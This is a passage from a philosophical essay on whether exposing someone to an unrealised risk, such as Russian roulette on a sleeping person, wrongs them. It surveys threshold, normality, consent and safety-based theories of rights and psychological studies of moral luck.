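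She also allows that a complete theory may combine the wrongness of killing with other explanations. With Sven Nyholm, she has argued that people who impose risks exercise a kind of dominating power over their victims. That would give the sleeper a complaint, since her housemate had the power to kill her. Adam would have no such complaint, because Beth only thought that she had the power to kill him. The man at the party did have that power over his friend, though he did not know it.

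## One bullet among 100,000 revolvers: does the size of the risk matter?

If the shooter breached a duty that she owed the sleeper, we should be able to say what the duty was. The obvious candidate is a duty not to expose other people to risks of harm, which would give the sleeper a matching right. But almost everything people do exposes somebody to some risk. Smith gives the example of a man making toast, who has perhaps one chance in several billion of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. The neighbour plainly has no right that the man not make toast. If people had a right against every risk, nobody could drive or light a stove without violating someone's rights. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

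The usual solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Any sensible threshold would be well below a one-in-six chance of death and well above the risk from the toaster.

### Thomson's doubts about a right against risk

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) did not think she could rely on either version of the right. In her example, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway. Someone who walks that way to work every morning sees the log in time and doesn't trip. If people have a right against every risk, the landowner infringed the walker's right, but he also infringed the right of a man who was in Hong Kong that day, since that man might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped. Thomson thought a theory of rights would be better if it did not imply this.

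A threshold would leave out the man in Hong Kong, but Thomson asked "how high is high?" She also pointed out that the size of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be, and that the log could have caused any of several harms, since the walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gets round this difficulty by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A 0.1 chance of a harm of 10 and a 0.1 chance of a harm of 20 then come to 3.

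We can measure the log's risk this way, but we still need to decide where to put the threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considered setting it at the smallest certain loss that violates a right. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates a right. A threshold that low would rule out a drive that gave one person by the roadside a one-in-a-million chance of death, since most people would rather lose a penny than take that chance.

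Thomson concluded that playing roulette on an unsuspecting man is wrong, but that we can explain why without saying he has a claim against it. In her view, it is wrong because it imposes a high risk of death on him and nothing in the circumstances justifies that. She allowed that a good enough reason might justify even a high risk.

### Adding revolvers

Smith's counterexample challenges both the threshold view and Thomson's explanation. Suppose the shooter has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with one bullet among them. She picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 600,000. If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, the figure Smith uses for illustration, the sleeper has no right against this. Thomson can't say that the act is wrong because the risk is high, since the risk isn't high. Lowering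 the threshold doesn't help, because the shooter can always add more revolvers. With enough revolvers, the sleeper would face less risk than the neighbour of the man making toast.

Yet Smith thinks the game still has all the signs of a rights violation that ordinary roulette has. He is inclined to think that even extreme force could be warranted to stop it. That is hard to accept, because someone who killed the shooter would be causing a certain death to prevent a 1-in-600,000 chance of one. But it does seem all right to wrestle the gun away from her, even though it would be wrong to use force to stop a man from using his toaster.

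The extra revolvers also weaken the explanation that she values the sleeper's life too little. By Lazar's calculation, with one revolver she acts as if that life is worth at most six times the fun of one round, but with 100,000 revolvers the limit rises to 600,000 times.

Thresholds also work badly when a risk is spread over many people. Suppose the shooter plays the 100,000-revolver game once on each of a million sleepers, with a fresh draw each time. No sleeper faces a risk above the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them will die is about 81 percent.

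Smith makes the point with an example adapted from McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, exposing his one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, or in a river, exposing each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between these figures, only using the pond infringes a right. Other things being equal, he should then choose the river, although this is about 63 percent likely to harm someone.

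### Letting small reasons outweigh small risks

McCarthy returns to the view that people have a right against every risk, but tries to avoid paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose a man falls ill and can survive only by taking an absent neighbour's medicine. He may take it, but he owes the neighbour compensation, which suggests that he did infringe a right. McCarthy thinks that the smaller the burden an infringement places on the victim, the less good it takes to justify it. A tiny risk is such a small burden that the pleasure of a Sunday drive is enough to justify it. On this view, making toast infringes a neighbour's right, but permissibly, and dumping the chemical in the river is worse than using the pond because it infringes a million rights.

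Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little that wanting toast outweighs it. McCarthy himself discusses another problem, which involves roulette. Suppose a driver out for pleasure on a Sunday has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, whose house he passes, and would get the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. The risk to Jones and the benefit to the driver are the same, yet many people would object only to the roulette. McCarthy replies that they are probably responding to the driver's intentions. A roulette player intends to impose the risk, while a Sunday driver merely foresees it, and an intended infringement may be harder to justify.

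Smith tests this reply by swapping the intentions. In one case, the shooter's toaster is broken, and someone else offers to make her toast if she plays the 100,000-revolver game on the sleeper. She doesn't want to endanger the sleeper, but Smith thinks her act is hardly better than before. In the other case, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster only to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. This is malicious, but Smith thinks that if the neighbour broke the man's fingers to prevent it, our sympathies would quickly shift to the man.

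The first case is slightly weaker than Smith needs, because the shooter arguably intends the risk. If the third party would not reward a round played with an empty gun, she is using the risk to get her toast. Smith doubts this because he takes her means to be the game, and perhaps not the risk. But the case of the malicious toast-maker is enough to make his point, because that man certainly intends the risk and still does nothing comparable to roulette.

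### How normal would the death be?

Smith himself proposes keeping the threshold but measuring risk by how *abnormal* it would be for the act to cause the harm. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation, so an improbable outcome need not be abnormal. For example, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but it needs no special explanation because some set has to come up.

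If the neighbour died in a fire, we would want to know how it happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable stood next to the toaster and the man had gone out. If the shooter killed the sleeper, we would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could just as well have been in that one. This is true whether she had one revolver or 100,000.

To make this more exact, Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the number of ranks between the most normal worlds in which the act happens and the most normal worlds in which it causes the harm. A fatal toaster fire might have an abnormality of seven. Death from roulette has an abnormality of zero, so the risk is the highest possible on this measure. Smith thinks people have a right against acts that might harm them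 if the abnormality of the harm is below some threshold.

Smith's theory handles Thomson's log case well. If the man who walks along the highway every morning tripped, no one would need to explain how he came to be there, but if the man in Hong Kong tripped, we would have to explain why he had flown home. Nozick knew of no theory that sorted risky acts by something other than their probability, but he speculated in a footnote that a satisfactory theory might do so, as Smith's does.

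It is less clear why people should have a right against normal harms in particular. Smith tentatively suggests that the reason has to do with responsibility. If the man's toast-making started a fire that killed his neighbour, the fire would be partly due to things he neither knew about nor controlled, so he would not be fully responsible. The shooter would be fully responsible for killing the sleeper, however many revolvers she had started with.

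### Where normality gives odd results

An example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard provides some evidence that people think about risk in this way. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) describe it in *A unified theory of risk*. One bomb will explode if a certain lottery ticket wins. Another will explode if a weak football team beats the best team by ten goals, the worst horse wins the Grand National by at least two kilometres, and the Queen of England spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. The first bomb seems riskier, even if we stipulate that the odds are the same. Hirvelä and Paterson doubt that this is just an error of judgment, since the first bomb still seems riskier when people know that the odds are equal. But some illusions also persist when we know about them, so this is not conclusive.

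They also argue that Smith's measure is too coarse. It makes a risk maximal if the harm happens in even one maximally normal world, so roulette with five bullets in six chambers would be no riskier than roulette with one bullet among 100,000 revolvers. Smith can accept this because he thinks that probability is also a legitimate measure of risk and that adding revolvers may make the game less bad. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that reinterpreting "maximal risk" partly avoids their criticisms.

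The river shows a more serious problem. Suppose it has a high fence and penalties for trespassing, but the probabilities are the same as before. It is then abnormal for any given person to be harmed. On Smith's view it is also abnormal for *anyone* to be harmed, because any world in which someone is harmed is a world in which a particular person is harmed. So if the harm is abnormal enough, dumping the chemical in the river infringes nobody's rights, even though it will probably hurt somebody. But if a million people live beside a river, it would be more surprising if nobody ever climbed the fence than if somebody did. Smith says that anyone who still thinks the river is always worse than the pond should explain this by something other than a right against risk.

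His account may also forbid too much. Suppose a woman puts granite worktops in her flat because she likes the look of them. She knows only that such stone can give off radon, a radioactive gas, usually in tiny amounts. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, discusses which risks people may ignore when making decisions. He says that on evidence like hers, a high level of radon would need no special explanation. Perhaps lung cancer in a neighbour who breathed it for years would need none either. If so, on his account she infringes the neighbour's right for the sake of decoration, however small the odds. Few people would agree if the odds were as low as they are with toast.

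### Is the game wrong because it is pointless?

A simpler explanation is that making toast is useful and roulette is not. Nozick suggested that a society might allow mining and trains but ban an equally risky game of roulette because the game is "insufficiently valuable". Smith answers that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone did it, and that roulette would be no better if a community treasured it as a tradition. We can add that a man who absent-mindedly switches on an empty toaster gains nothing but does not seem to wrong his neighbour.

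Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, offers a better version of this explanation. He thought people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue their own aims. Nearly everyone would accept the danger from other people's toasters in return for using their own, but hardly anyone would accept being a target in return for being allowed to play roulette on strangers. This agreement also explains why we leave the malicious toast-maker alone, since the general permission to use toasters covers him. It allows the granite worktops too, which are hard to allow on Smith's account. Nozick objected that the bargain is unfair to children who die from other people's risks before they can benefit from taking their own. That is a real drawback, but it comes with allowing cars and trains at all.

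### When the shooter has a good reason

So far the shooter has played for fun or for toast. Suppose instead that a kidnapper will kill a hostage unless the shooter plays one round on the sleeper. The last column of the table gives the verdicts most people would probably reach.

| Act | Chance of death | Would the death need a special explanation? | Reason for acting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
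| Using a toaster | One in billions | Yes | To make toast | Permissible |
| Using a toaster | One in billions | Yes | To endanger the neighbour | Spiteful, but no grounds for force |
| Roulette, one revolver | 1 in 6 | No | Amusement | Wrong |
| Roulette, 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | No | Amusement or toast | Wrong |
| Roulette, 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | No | To save the hostage | Permissible |
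| Roulette, one revolver | 1 in 6 | No | To save the hostage | Disputed |

The odds make little difference to whether the shooter may play for fun, but they matter a great deal once she has a serious reason. Many people who would let her play with 100,000 revolvers to save the hostage would hesitate if she had only one, and most would refuse if five of its six chambers were loaded. The sleeper's death would be an equally normal outcome in each case, so normality can't explain the difference. McCarthy's sliding scale explains it easily, since a greater risk needs a greater good to justify it. But his scale alone can't explain why no amount of amusement justifies the risk, however many revolvers there are. Explaining that requires something like Smith's right or Fried's bargain.

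Her motive matters less than the reason she has. If she saves the hostage but enjoys pulling the trigger, we may think worse of her, but we would hardly say she should have let the hostage die.

Even when saving the hostage justifies the game, the shooter seems to owe the sleeper at least an account of what she did and why. The man with the toaster owes his neighbour no such account. This difference is some evidence that the shooter infringed a right, though permissibly, like the man who took the medicine. Her apparent debt to the sleeper is hard to explain if the sleeper can complain only about her fault, because in this case she is not at fault.

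## Secret trespass and a passenger kept off a doomed plane: being wronged without being harmed

Some familiar wrongs leave their victims no worse off, so the shooter could have broken a duty she owed the sleeper even if she did the sleeper no harm. This may seem odd, because the duties people owe one another seem to exist largely to protect them from harm. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace, so you never find out. Most people would say that he wronged you, even though you weren't using the bed.

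Common law courts take the same view. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints an 1835 judgment about a man who took a surveyor onto someone else's unenclosed land and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The higher court disagreed, holding that every unauthorized entry is a trespass, though the extent of the injury might affect the damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that courts can award nominal damages just to recognize that a wrong took place.

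Ripstein bases his explanation on Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. He argues that taking this seriously means giving up Mill's other idea, that the law may restrict only harmful conduct. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, explains that Ripstein later described rights over one's body and property as a kind of authority. On this view, you decide who may use your bed, whether or not you have good reasons, so the napper wrongs you by making a decision that was yours. Gardner thinks this authority still needs a justification. He suggests that giving owners wide control may lead to less waste and cruelty than other systems would, even though some owners use it foolishly. If so, the rule against napping in strangers' beds could be justified by its generally good effects, even though this nap had no bad ones.

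This explanation is harder to apply to the sleeper, because nothing touched her. Suppose a man flies a kite next to your garden, with a one-in-six chance that it will land in your flower bed, and it lands in the road. He has not trespassed, and you have little to complain about. A right that others stay out of your garden does not obviously include a right that they avoid any risk of entering it. Nor can we fully explain the wrong by saying that the shooter used her housemate as a prop in a game, because she would have used her in the same way by pointing a toy gun at her, so the danger must matter too.

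In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Tadros (2011) argues that Ripstein's principle is especially unattractive as a way of protecting people who lack the capacity for sovereignty. The baby in the roulette case would therefore be a problem for the principle, as it was for Oberdiek's account of autonomy. Tadros concludes that a sound theory of what the law may prohibit needs both harm and interference with sovereignty, as independent ideas.

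### Betrayals and violations that nobody discovers

An undetected betrayal is closer to the roulette case. In his essay "Death", Thomas Nagel argued that a man suffers a misfortune, and so is harmed, when his friends secretly ridicule and despise him, even if it never affects him. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and not the other way round. A hedonist would deny that the man was harmed, but could agree with Nagel that he has a complaint against his friends. His complaint therefore does not seem to depend on who is right about harm.

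A pure risk can also be a risk of betrayal. Suppose a friend borrows your diary and leaves it open on a café table for an hour, to amuse herself by seeing whether anyone will read it. Nobody does. Unlike the man with the kite, she seems to have wronged you, because friends owe each other care with their secrets. The shooter was similarly careless with something much more important. However, the shooter may be a stranger, and a stranger cannot betray anyone's trust. To use the comparison, we would have to add that everyone owes everyone else this kind of care with their lives. That is plausible, but close to what we were trying to show.

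Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, imagine a man who rapes an unconscious woman. She is not injured, neither she nor anyone else ever learns of it, and the man dies in an accident as he leaves. Gardner and Shute hold that he wronged her gravely although the rape affected nobody's prospects. They argue that when victims do know, reactions such as humiliation and loss of trust are reasonable only if the rapist had already done something to warrant them, so the wrong cannot consist in those reactions. A later critic replies that trauma can be a response of the nervous system, which does not depend on what the victim thinks about the act. This casts doubt on whether the rape was harmless, but even if it was, the woman's complaint would be just as serious.

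The victims of the napper, the disloyal friends and the rapist had a complaint without knowing it, so the sleeper's ignorance does not prevent her from having one. But in each case someone did more to the victim than expose them to a risk, so these cases don't establish that a person can have a complaint about a gun that did not fire.

### The plane and the hitmen

In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen (2022) compares the roulette case with one in which a wrong turns out well for the victim. A flight attendant refuses to let a passenger board because he dislikes her. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on it. On the counterfactual account of harm, the attendant greatly benefited the passenger, since she would otherwise be dead. Yet Bowen thinks the attendant violated her rights.

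This is a difficulty for the interest theory of rights. On this theory, one person has a right against another only if, and because, her wellbeing is important enough to place the other under a duty. The theory explains why the duty is owed to *her*, and why someone who breaks it wrongs her and does not merely act badly. Its main rival, the will theory, connects rights with the power to insist on a duty or waive it, so it has difficulty explaining how babies can have rights. But the passenger would have died if the attendant had done her duty, and the sleeper's life would have been no better if the shooter had done hers. So it is hard to see how the passenger's or the sleeper's wellbeing could have been the basis of the duty owed to her.

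We might say that the attendant still harmed the passenger in one respect, by spoiling her plans for the day, and that the passenger's right protects her from that harm. Bowen replies with a case about two hitmen. One secretly follows the other on every job, hoping to impress her by killing the victim if she ever fails, but she never does. Each victim is no worse off in any respect than if she had not fired, because her admirer would have shot him at the same instant. Yet the victim surely had a right that she not kill him.

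Interest theorists have another answer, which Kurki (2018) sets out in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*. They say the duty behind a right need only be of a kind that *typically* benefits people like the right-holder. In Matthew Kramer's example, a son has a duty to make monthly payments to his mother. The money makes her listless and she turns to drink, but she still has a right to it because such payments usually benefit people. Similarly, passengers usually benefit from being allowed onto their planes.

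Bowen considers a similar proposal about what happens under normal circumstances. In reply, he imagines that assassination agencies start sending all their hitmen out in pairs. It would then be normal for the first hitman's shot to make no difference. In his more realistic example, polluting factories always appear close together because they need cheap land, workers and a river for their waste. If any one factory's pollution is enough to do all the harm, each owner can truthfully say that the neighbours would normally have suffered just as much without his factory.

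Kramer could answer that being killed or poisoned is typically bad for human beings, however the agencies and factories are organized. This seems right, but the answer works only if we describe the duty broadly. In a typical round of Russian roulette, the gun does not fire. To say that the shooter's duty typically protects people, we have to group her act with other ways of firing guns at people. Perry raised a similar problem about objective risk, which also depends on how we group trigger pulls.

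### Looking at what could easily have happened

Bowen's own solution is to consider close possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. According to his Safety Condition, one person has a right that another not do something only if, and because, the act makes her worse off than she is in at least one close world. The difference in her wellbeing must also be large enough to ground a duty.

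To apply this, we compare a world where the person does the act with one where they don't. Neither has to be the world that first comes to mind.

| Case | What happened | What would otherwise have happened | The comparison Bowen uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary punch | The punch hurts the victim | No punch | Being punched and not being punched |
| The plane | The passenger misses the flight | She boards and dies | Missing the flight and landing safely |
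| The hitmen | The first hitman kills the victim | The second kills him | Being killed and nobody shooting |
| Roulette | The gun clicks | Nobody plays | Being shot and nobody playing |

In the roulette case, Bowen varies how the act turned out instead of varying the alternative, as he does with the plane and the hitmen. The shooter loaded one round, spun the cylinder and pulled the trigger. In a close world where she does the same, the cylinder stops at a different chamber and the gun fires. We compare that world with one in which she never plays and the sleeper wakes up as usual. The sleeper is far worse off if she is shot, and the loss of her life is clearly serious enough to ground a duty. The Safety Condition is only a necessary condition for having a right, but Bowen assumes that the sleeper meets the other conditions.

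This solution has the advantage of not requiring the sleeper to want anything, so it protects a baby and an adult who is indifferent to risk. It also seems to cover the game with 100,000 revolvers. For the sleeper to die, the shooter need only have picked up a different gun, so the death is a close possibility even though it is very improbable. Similarly, on Smith's account, the death would need no special explanation.

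But if the duty rests on the difference between living and dying, it seems equally strong whether there is one revolver or 100,000. We would then expect playing the game to save a hostage to be equally hard to justify in both cases, which most people would deny. Bowen could say that the odds affect how easily a good reason outweighs the right, but the Safety Condition does not imply this.

Bowen also has to explain why it should matter what could easily have happened. One of his reasons is that rights otherwise depend too much on luck. Without the Safety Condition, the attendant would avoid violating the passenger's right only because the plane happened to crash. Bowen also says that we owe it to others to take care not to harm them. Someone asked to keep Williamson's ball still takes more care by putting it in the hollow than by balancing it on the cone. Lazar appeals to people's control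 over their lives, but Bowen avoids this explanation because it would leave out babies.

This comparison is persuasive when both people can see the cone. If the ball is resting on a hidden spring, someone may be as careful as possible and still leave it where it could easily roll. That would count against her under the Safety Condition, so a duty to take care does not fully support the condition.

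Bowen admits that we could put the same comparison into the definition of harm instead of the theory of rights. The shooter would then have harmed the sleeper, because she could easily have left the sleeper worse off. He prefers to put it into the theory of rights, partly because he does not think exposure to risk is a harm. Some of the disagreement over whether the sleeper was harmed or only wronged may therefore be about where to put this comparison. The choice still matters, because if we put safety into the definition of harm, we again have to explain why a man struck by lightning does not suffer more if he was standing in a more exposed spot.

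### The blank cartridge again

Bowen offers the Safety Condition as an alternative to evidence-relative views of rights. He thinks those views wrongly imply that a person's rights change when other people get new evidence. They can also leave someone with no right against conduct that will injure him, if nobody had reason to expect the injury. On the Safety Condition, even though the man at the party mistook a live gun for a toy, his friend can have a right that he not pull the trigger, because the gun could easily have fired.

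The condition is harder to apply to Beth, who fired a blank at Adam believing that it was live. We have to look for a close world in which she fires the gun and Adam is shot. If her box held only blanks, we won't find one by changing the position of the cylinder or giving her a different cartridge from the box. But if an identical box of live rounds stood next to hers in the shop, she could easily have bought that one, so Adam may have been wronged. If the shop sold only blanks, there may be no close world in which he was shot, and then Beth did not violate his right. It is strange that Adam's complaint should depend on what else was on the shelf.

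Bowen has a doubt about pure risk that makes this problem worse. He asks how much he would pay to avoid exposure to a danger that he knew would not materialize, and answers, "Little, if anything". He takes this to suggest that close worlds may stop mattering once we know they will not come about. Adam's guardian had the same attitude to the lottery machine once she had heard the prediction. Bowen insists that this version of his view is still very far from an evidence-relative one, because rights would depend only on facts, some of which lose their relevance when people know enough. But he would then have to say who needs to know. If it is the shooter, the view starts to resemble the evidence-relative one he rejects. If a bystander's knowledge were enough, anyone could remove the sleeper's right by looking inside the revolver, without telling the shooter.

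### Too many rights, and too few

Because there are so many close worlds, the Safety Condition may imply rights that nobody has. Suppose the attendant lets the passenger board the doomed plane. She is then worse off than in a close world in which he turned her away, so the condition may imply that she has a right to be turned away. Bowen also imagines a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient with a burst aneurysm, who will certainly die without surgery. On some accounts of closeness, there is a close world in which a tiny miracle stops the bleeding. The operation leaves the patient worse off than she is in that world, but she surely has no right against the surgeon's performing it.

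Bowen deals with the surgeon by counting only worlds that obey our laws of nature. For the plane, he first answers that a crash requires a lot to go wrong, so on most flights there is no close world in which the plane crashes, and passengers do not generally have a right to be turned away. This doesn't cover a plane that does crash, but Bowen says that even then the attendant who lets the passenger board does not *cause* her to be worse off. He grants that this answer depends on a theory of causation that he does not supply. He can also add other conditions, because the Safety Condition is only necessary. Many philosophers think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it, and harder to justify intending harm than foreseeing it. An attendant who welcomes a passenger aboard neither does nor intends the harm.

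These answers are reasonable for planes and surgeons but less convincing for ordinary driving. Suppose a careful driver passes a pedestrian on a narrow street. If she sneezed at the wrong moment, she might hit him. That would break no law of nature, little would have to go wrong, and she would be the one doing the harm. She does not intend harm, but neither does a shooter who plays for fun. So if the sneeze is a close enough possibility to count, the pedestrian seems to have as much of a right against her as the sleeper has against the shooter, which brings back the paralysis problem. Bowen could say that the driver permissibly infringes the pedestrian's right, as McCarthy does, or that a sneeze at that exact moment is a more distant possibility than it seems. The second answer would require a more precise measure of closeness than he gives.

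The condition may also give people too few rights. Suppose a hundred more hitmen are waiting, each ready to shoot if the one before fails. The victim survives only in worlds where all of them act differently, and those worlds may be too far away to count. Bowen suggests that because these changes are so similar, they do not add up to a great distance, though he notes that this would not work for a victim threatened by a hitman, then a boulder, then lightning. He also suggests replacing "close" with "relevant", but then we may have to know who has a right before we can tell which worlds are relevant. Finally, he is willing to consider that a truly doomed person may have no right against one more person who makes sure they die, but this is hard to believe when that person is the hitman who actually fires.

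### How the sleeper would feel if she found out

An anonymous reader asked Bowen to explain further why it is intuitive that the shooter violated a right. He answered in a footnote that if the sleeper found out, she would feel wronged, not merely think that the shooter had acted wrongly. Many philosophers think that a person is wronged only if somebody has violated a right of hers, so Bowen takes the feeling as a sign that she had one.

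But the case was designed so that she never finds out. When we imagine her learning about the gun at breakfast, we also imagine her being frightened and realizing that she has been living with someone who would do this. Bowen set these effects aside when he asked whether she was harmed. If they are what makes her feel wronged, her imagined reaction is evidence about a case in which she finds out, not about this one.

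Gardner and Shute's argument offers a partial defence. The sleeper would be angry with the shooter about what happened in the night, not for upsetting her at breakfast, and it would be odd to think that she had no reason for anger until she felt it. However, this assumes that her anger would be reasonable, which someone who denies that she was wronged would dispute.

Suppose the sleeper learns about the game at ninety, from a diary found long after the shooter's death. She is in no danger, and it is too late to move out. Her anger might be milder, but she would probably still feel that the shooter had wronged her. If she learned instead that a tree had nearly fallen on her that night, she might shudder, but she would not feel wronged. So her feeling of being wronged does not seem to be just delayed fear.

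The sleeper's feeling of being wronged may still be a reaction to the shooter's attitude and not to the danger. Adam would presumably feel wronged if he learned that Beth had tried to shoot him, even if he also knew that the round was a blank and that the shop had sold only blanks. If we trust his feeling, the Safety Condition leaves out someone who was wronged; otherwise, Bowen needs a reason to trust the sleeper's feeling but not Adam's.

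Bowen's later work gives another reason for caution. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) describes Alma, who chooses to deplete resources, making life slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later. The people alive in that later period have lives worth living, and would never have existed if she had conserved the resources. Bowen and Goodrich think Alma acts impermissibly but wrongs no one. Yet many of those later people would surely feel wronged if they read about her choice in a history book. On Bowen and Goodrich's view they would be mistaken, so a person can feel wronged, and not merely disapprove, when nobody has violated her rights.

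## Experiments on failed attempts and lucky escapes: what people's judgments respond to

Philosophers who discuss the roulette case mostly rely on their own reactions and expect readers to share them. Psychologists have studied how people react to failed attempts and to carelessness that happens to hurt nobody. Their results are relevant to the sleeper's case, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

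Hal and Peter drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control of their cars in the snow. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, says that in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter could get up to fifteen years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet few people would want to punish them equally. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when the right judgment of a person seems to depend on things outside that person's control. The shooter whose gun did not fire was lucky in the same way as Hal, so it matters how far people's judgments depend on such luck.

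### Belief, desire and outcome

Cushman wrote stories that varied what a person believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks the heat will reach it or does not. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories, each with eight versions. Volunteers on a website read one version of each story and answered a single question about it on a seven-point scale, and 160 people answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation in their ratings each factor explained.

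| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People's ratings of wrongness depended heavily on whether Jenny thought she would burn her partner, and hardly at all on whether she did. This fits the guess that Beth's blank would seem about as bad as a live round. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review later research in *Mental states* and also conclude that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's state of mind, while outcomes matter more for blame and punishment.

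The importance of belief also suggests that the shooter cannot excuse herself by saying she did not want the sleeper dead. Cushman remarks that serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you have no desire to hurt the guest. But the agents in his experiments either thought their act would cause harm or thought it would not. The shooter thinks hers probably won't, and the experiments do not show how much weight people give to believing there is a one-in-six chance of harm.

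In another experiment, Cushman changed the harmless ending. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. Although Jenny's act is the same, people who read this version assigned her much less blame and punishment than those who read the harmless one, and rated her act only slightly less wrong. By analogy, people might blame the shooter less if the gun clicked and the sleeper then died in an unrelated fire. It is hard to see how a fire could make the game more excusable, so blame seems a poor guide to what was wrong with it.

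Cushman proposes that people judge in two ways at once. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from an act and consider what the person believed and wanted. When there is no harm, they can judge only in the second way. If he is right, people who condemn the shooter are mostly responding to her beliefs and desires. They may still think she wronged the sleeper, because on an evidence-relative view her duty to the sleeper also depends on what she had reason to believe. Cushman asked participants only about Jenny, and did not ask whether her partner deserved an apology.

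### Seeing one ending or both

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, used a story closer to pure risk. A mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a bath, tells him to stay there and goes to answer the phone. When she comes back five minutes later, he either has drowned or is still standing where she left him. If he is safe, he has been in a danger that did not harm him and that he is too young to understand.

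When 196 participants each read only one ending, they judged the unlucky mother more harshly. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, conventionally a small-to-medium effect, and 0.79 for punishment, a large one. When another 95 people read both endings, 89 percent gave the two mothers identical ratings for wrongness and 87 percent for blame, but only 64 percent thought the mothers deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Machery found much the same with a toymaker who uses paint that may contain lead. Of 320 people who read both endings, 89 percent rated the toymakers' acts equally wrong, but only 55 percent would have punished them equally.

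Kneer and Machery attribute much of the difference to hindsight. In a larger experiment, each participant saw only one ending. Those told that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those told he was safe. A drowning seems more likely once it has happened, so the unlucky mother seems more careless. Kneer and Machery regard this as a mistake, since what matters is how likely an accident was when she left the room. Most people seem to correct this mistake when they can compare the endings.

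Hindsight can't explain why people object to the roulette game, because knowing that the gun did not fire should make the game seem safer than it was. The one-in-six odds also leave readers less to guess about the risk. In the same experiment, people who rated the lucky mother's conduct gave it an average of 5.17 out of 7 for wrongness, compared with 6.00 for the unlucky mother's. So people can condemn a risk quite strongly even when they know that the bad outcome did not happen.

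The shooter's recklessness falls between the cases that psychologists usually study. Nobes et al. (2023) observe that most researchers have varied only intention and outcome, and have overlooked negligence. The mother is negligent because she thinks her son will stay where he is. In the worst version of her story, Jenny intends to burn her partner. The shooter knows about the danger and accepts it for fun, which is worse than the mother's carelessness but different from attempted murder.

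Kneer and Machery recruited Americans online and call for studies in other cultures and languages. They found that judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness, whereas in Cushman's data they resembled judgments of punishment. Cushman suggested to them that the difference might be because he had asked about "blame" and they had asked who was "blameworthy". If such a small change matters, researchers should be careful when they ask people whether the sleeper was "harmed" or "wronged".

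### Seeing harm because the act seems wrong

If a researcher asked ordinary people whether the shooter harmed the sleeper, many might say yes. That answer would support Finkelstein and Placani only if people had first noticed a harm, rather than inferring one from the fact that the shooter wronged the sleeper.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose that people understand every moral wrong as something an intentional agent does to a suffering victim. If either the agent or the victim is missing, people tend to supply one, a tendency called "dyadic completion". Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) apply this idea to supposedly harmless wrongs and argue that people automatically see victims in them. In *The theory of dyadic morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) describe a loop in which perceiving harm makes an act seem immoral and judging it immoral makes people perceive harm.

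If they are right, "she was harmed" may mean little more than that the shooter acted wrongly. We could not then use the harm to explain the wrong, because people would have inferred the harm from the wrong. Niemi and Young (2016) similarly argue that people usually classify an event as harm only after identifying one party as the offender and another as the victim. This could explain why the roulette game seems to harm the sleeper but a storm with the same odds does not, since a storm has no offender.

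However, the dyadic theory has its own difficulty with the sleeper, who does not suffer. Either people imagine suffering that the case rules out, or they can condemn an act without perceiving any suffering. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) object that the theory seems to imply that people can be morally offended only by acts they think cause suffering.

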